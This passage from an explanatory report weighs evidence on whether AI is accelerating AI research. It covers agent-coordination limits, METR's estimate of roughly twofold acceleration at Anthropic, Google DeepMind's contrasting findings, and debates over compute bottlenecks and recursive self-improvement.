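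Forethought concludes that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. If so, limited computing power would do little to stop an acceleration early on but could slow it greatly later. Forethought gives a 10% to 40% chance that software progress alone could make training at least 100,000 times as effective within a year. In the table, changing ρ between −0.2 and 0 makes only a modest difference when labour has grown 50-fold, but a difference of more than 40 times when it has grown a million-fold. Data from today's companies can't easily show which value is right, because those companies haven't yet reached the point where these values give clearly different results.

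### Work that many agents can't share

Even a company with plenty of chips might not be able to use a million agents productively. If two research teams discover the same algorithm, the second discovery adds almost nothing, whereas a second factory making the same product doubles the output. Agents have to divide a problem into different useful tasks and combine the results, and this gets harder as their number grows.

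Trammell, who heads economics research at Epoch AI, describes the limit with a simple rule. The amount of useful research is whichever is smaller, the labour and other resources available or the amount that current methods can coordinate:

useful research = min(available resources, what methods can coordinate)

If a company has a million agents but knows how to use only 10,000 at once, it gets the work of 10,000. Doubling the number of agents achieves nothing until the company finds a better way to organise them. In most earlier models of AI research, by contrast, doubling the number of researchers always brings the same proportional gain.

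Progress then depends on how fast coordination improves. If coordination keeps up with the supply of agents, the rule makes no difference, and progress could accelerate as quickly as the earlier models predict. If it improves more slowly than the supply but faster than technology in general, progress still accelerates, but later. If it improves more slowly than technology in general, automating research could permanently raise a company's rate of progress, but the rate wouldn't keep rising.

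Agents have some advantages over people here. A company can start a new agent with the same knowledge as an existing one, and agents can share code and records without months of training. But copies of one model tend to have the same ideas. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The agent in Anthropic's trial with 50 analysts nearly always made the same choices when left to itself. A commenter on the three companies imagined 1,000 AI research groups reaching the same 20 insights 50 times each.

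This objection applies much more to the number of researchers at AutomatedCorp (200,000) than to their speed. In one year, an agent that thinks 50 times as fast can get through 50 years of dependent steps without coordinating with anyone. Greenblatt pointed out that even with a severe penalty for working in parallel, 50 times the staff would be worth about a fivefold increase in speed. If Trammell is right, adding staff would eventually stop helping, but a company could still gain from making each agent faster or cleverer.

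Nobody has measured how many agents can work on a problem before additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The experiment would show when this repetition sets in and how far better coordination tools can postpone it.

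### What Anthropic and Google have found

The best public evidence on whether AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about 15 employees, and studied internal records of test scores, training computation, staffing and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

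| Measure | Speed compared with earlier |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |
| Growth in Anthropic's internal capability index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same, with other reasonable methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The same, including other developers' models | 1.4 times |

The overall judgement compares the current pace with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It covers well-specified tasks, and the benchmarks behind it are increasingly saturated, meaning models score too close to the maximum for further gains to show clearly. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that about 80% of the current acceleration comes from AI. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of the increase, Anthropic's pace would be 1.2 without AI's help,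 so AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast.

Readers can't check most of this. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The removed material includes details of what is holding research back, which readers would need to separate human delay from other limits.

A doubling of overall progress could require a much larger gain for the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. Models improve both because companies find better algorithms and because they train with more computation. If each used to supply half of the growth, and only the algorithms have sped up, then progress in algorithms has to triple for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and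 experiments, and Cotra assumes that they matter equally:

progress in algorithms = √(labour × computing for experiments)

Labour therefore has to increase four to nine times, the square of two to three. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's estimate for today is about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. But people often overestimate how much AI helps them, and METR once found that software developers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had slowed them by about 20%.

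By Amdahl's law, researchers can be ten times as productive only if the work they still do themselves takes at most a tenth of the time the whole job used to take. People can't read or think ten times as fast, so if Cotra's tenfold estimate is right, agents must have taken over nearly everything else, or each advance must need fewer human answers than before. The estimate depends on several assumptions, though, and if the gain were only fourfold, the work left to people could take up to a quarter of the original time.

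Kwa reasons from the amount of code that Anthropic's contributors added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as from 2021 to 2024. Suppose they used to spend half their time coding, and every unit of research needs fixed amounts of code and of other work, such as planning and judging results. Even if coding became instant, they could only double the time they spent on the other work, so they could use at most twice as much code. If the extra code is useful, an eightfold increase rules out such a rigid limit. Using the Cobb–Douglas equation instead, Kwa estimates that each researcher gets about 8^0.5, or 2.8, times as much done.

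The proviso matters because, in an earlier METR trial, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa also describes colleagues producing tools they would never have bothered to write by hand, including a diagram of every dependency in a project. Correcting for longer code, and for AI helping most with the least important code, lowers the estimate to about two. Human judgement doesn't seem to cap research as strictly as the simplest argument implies, but it could still be slowing it a great deal.

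By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to the news site Decrypt. Its internal index of capabilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, but the company attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The term here refers to AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

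The two statements don't have to conflict. AI could be doing a large share of the work while progress stays on its old trend, because each improvement now takes more work than the last. The situation may also have changed between the two statements. However, a remark in an interview is weaker evidence than a steady index, and Kavukcuoglu gave no figure to compare with METR's.

Neither company's results isolate the effect of human delay. Anthropic's speed doubled while people still made the major decisions, so waiting for them can't have limited the speedup to less than that. But in the example of a 120-hour loop, agents 50 times as fast made the loop 2.4 times as fast without any cut in human waiting, so a company could double its speed and still be close to the limit that people impose. Google's steady progress could mean that its agents spend most of their time waiting for people, but a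 shortage of chips or ideas becoming harder to find could explain it just as well.

### What stops progress next

O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, accepts that AI has made Anthropic's teams more productive but doubts that this will lead to runaway progress. Engineers can now prepare a test in hours instead of days, but they still need chips, electricity and clean data to run it. On this view, when people work faster, the queues for hardware and for checking results get longer.

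The equations support a version of this. With Greenblatt's exponents and no extra computing, researchers have to become 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of research, more than 12 times as fast to double it twice, and 44 times as fast to double it three times. The first doubling is therefore weak evidence that more will follow. A sceptic can also point to METR's lower figure of 1.4, which includes other developers' models, and to its finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people.

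Those who expect rapid acceleration answer that companies do have extra computing. Kwa says it is tripling every year, which by itself makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year under the same equation. If computing grew eightfold in two years while researchers became 3.5 times as fast, research would go 5.1 times as fast. Better models are also better researchers, so the gain in labour could exceed 3.5 times. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year.

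Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also stresses that METR saw no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement.) Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reads the assessment the same way, but only for the next year. METR's assessment is the strongest evidence that acceleration can continue, because its team saw data that the sceptics haven't. But it is hard to evaluate because, as Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

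The sceptics' limits mostly apply when labour grows much faster than computing, whereas METR's finding covers a year in which both are growing. So both sides could be right, with further acceleration in 2027 and a slowdown some years later. The case for a fast and lasting acceleration depends heavily on whether small experiments predict what works in large models, because a company can't buy enough chips to repeat near-frontier runs thousands of times. If they do, computing wouldn't limit research much for a long time, and the difficulty of coordinating agents might limit it sooner. Otherwise, waiting for chips may already delay some projects more than waiting for people does.

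A company could find out what limits its research by watching its queues. If agents' proposals pile up while every chip is busy, more computing power would help. If chips sit idle while finished results wait for someone to read them, people are still the limit. If the chips are busy with experiments that mostly repeat one another, the company has more agents than it can use well.
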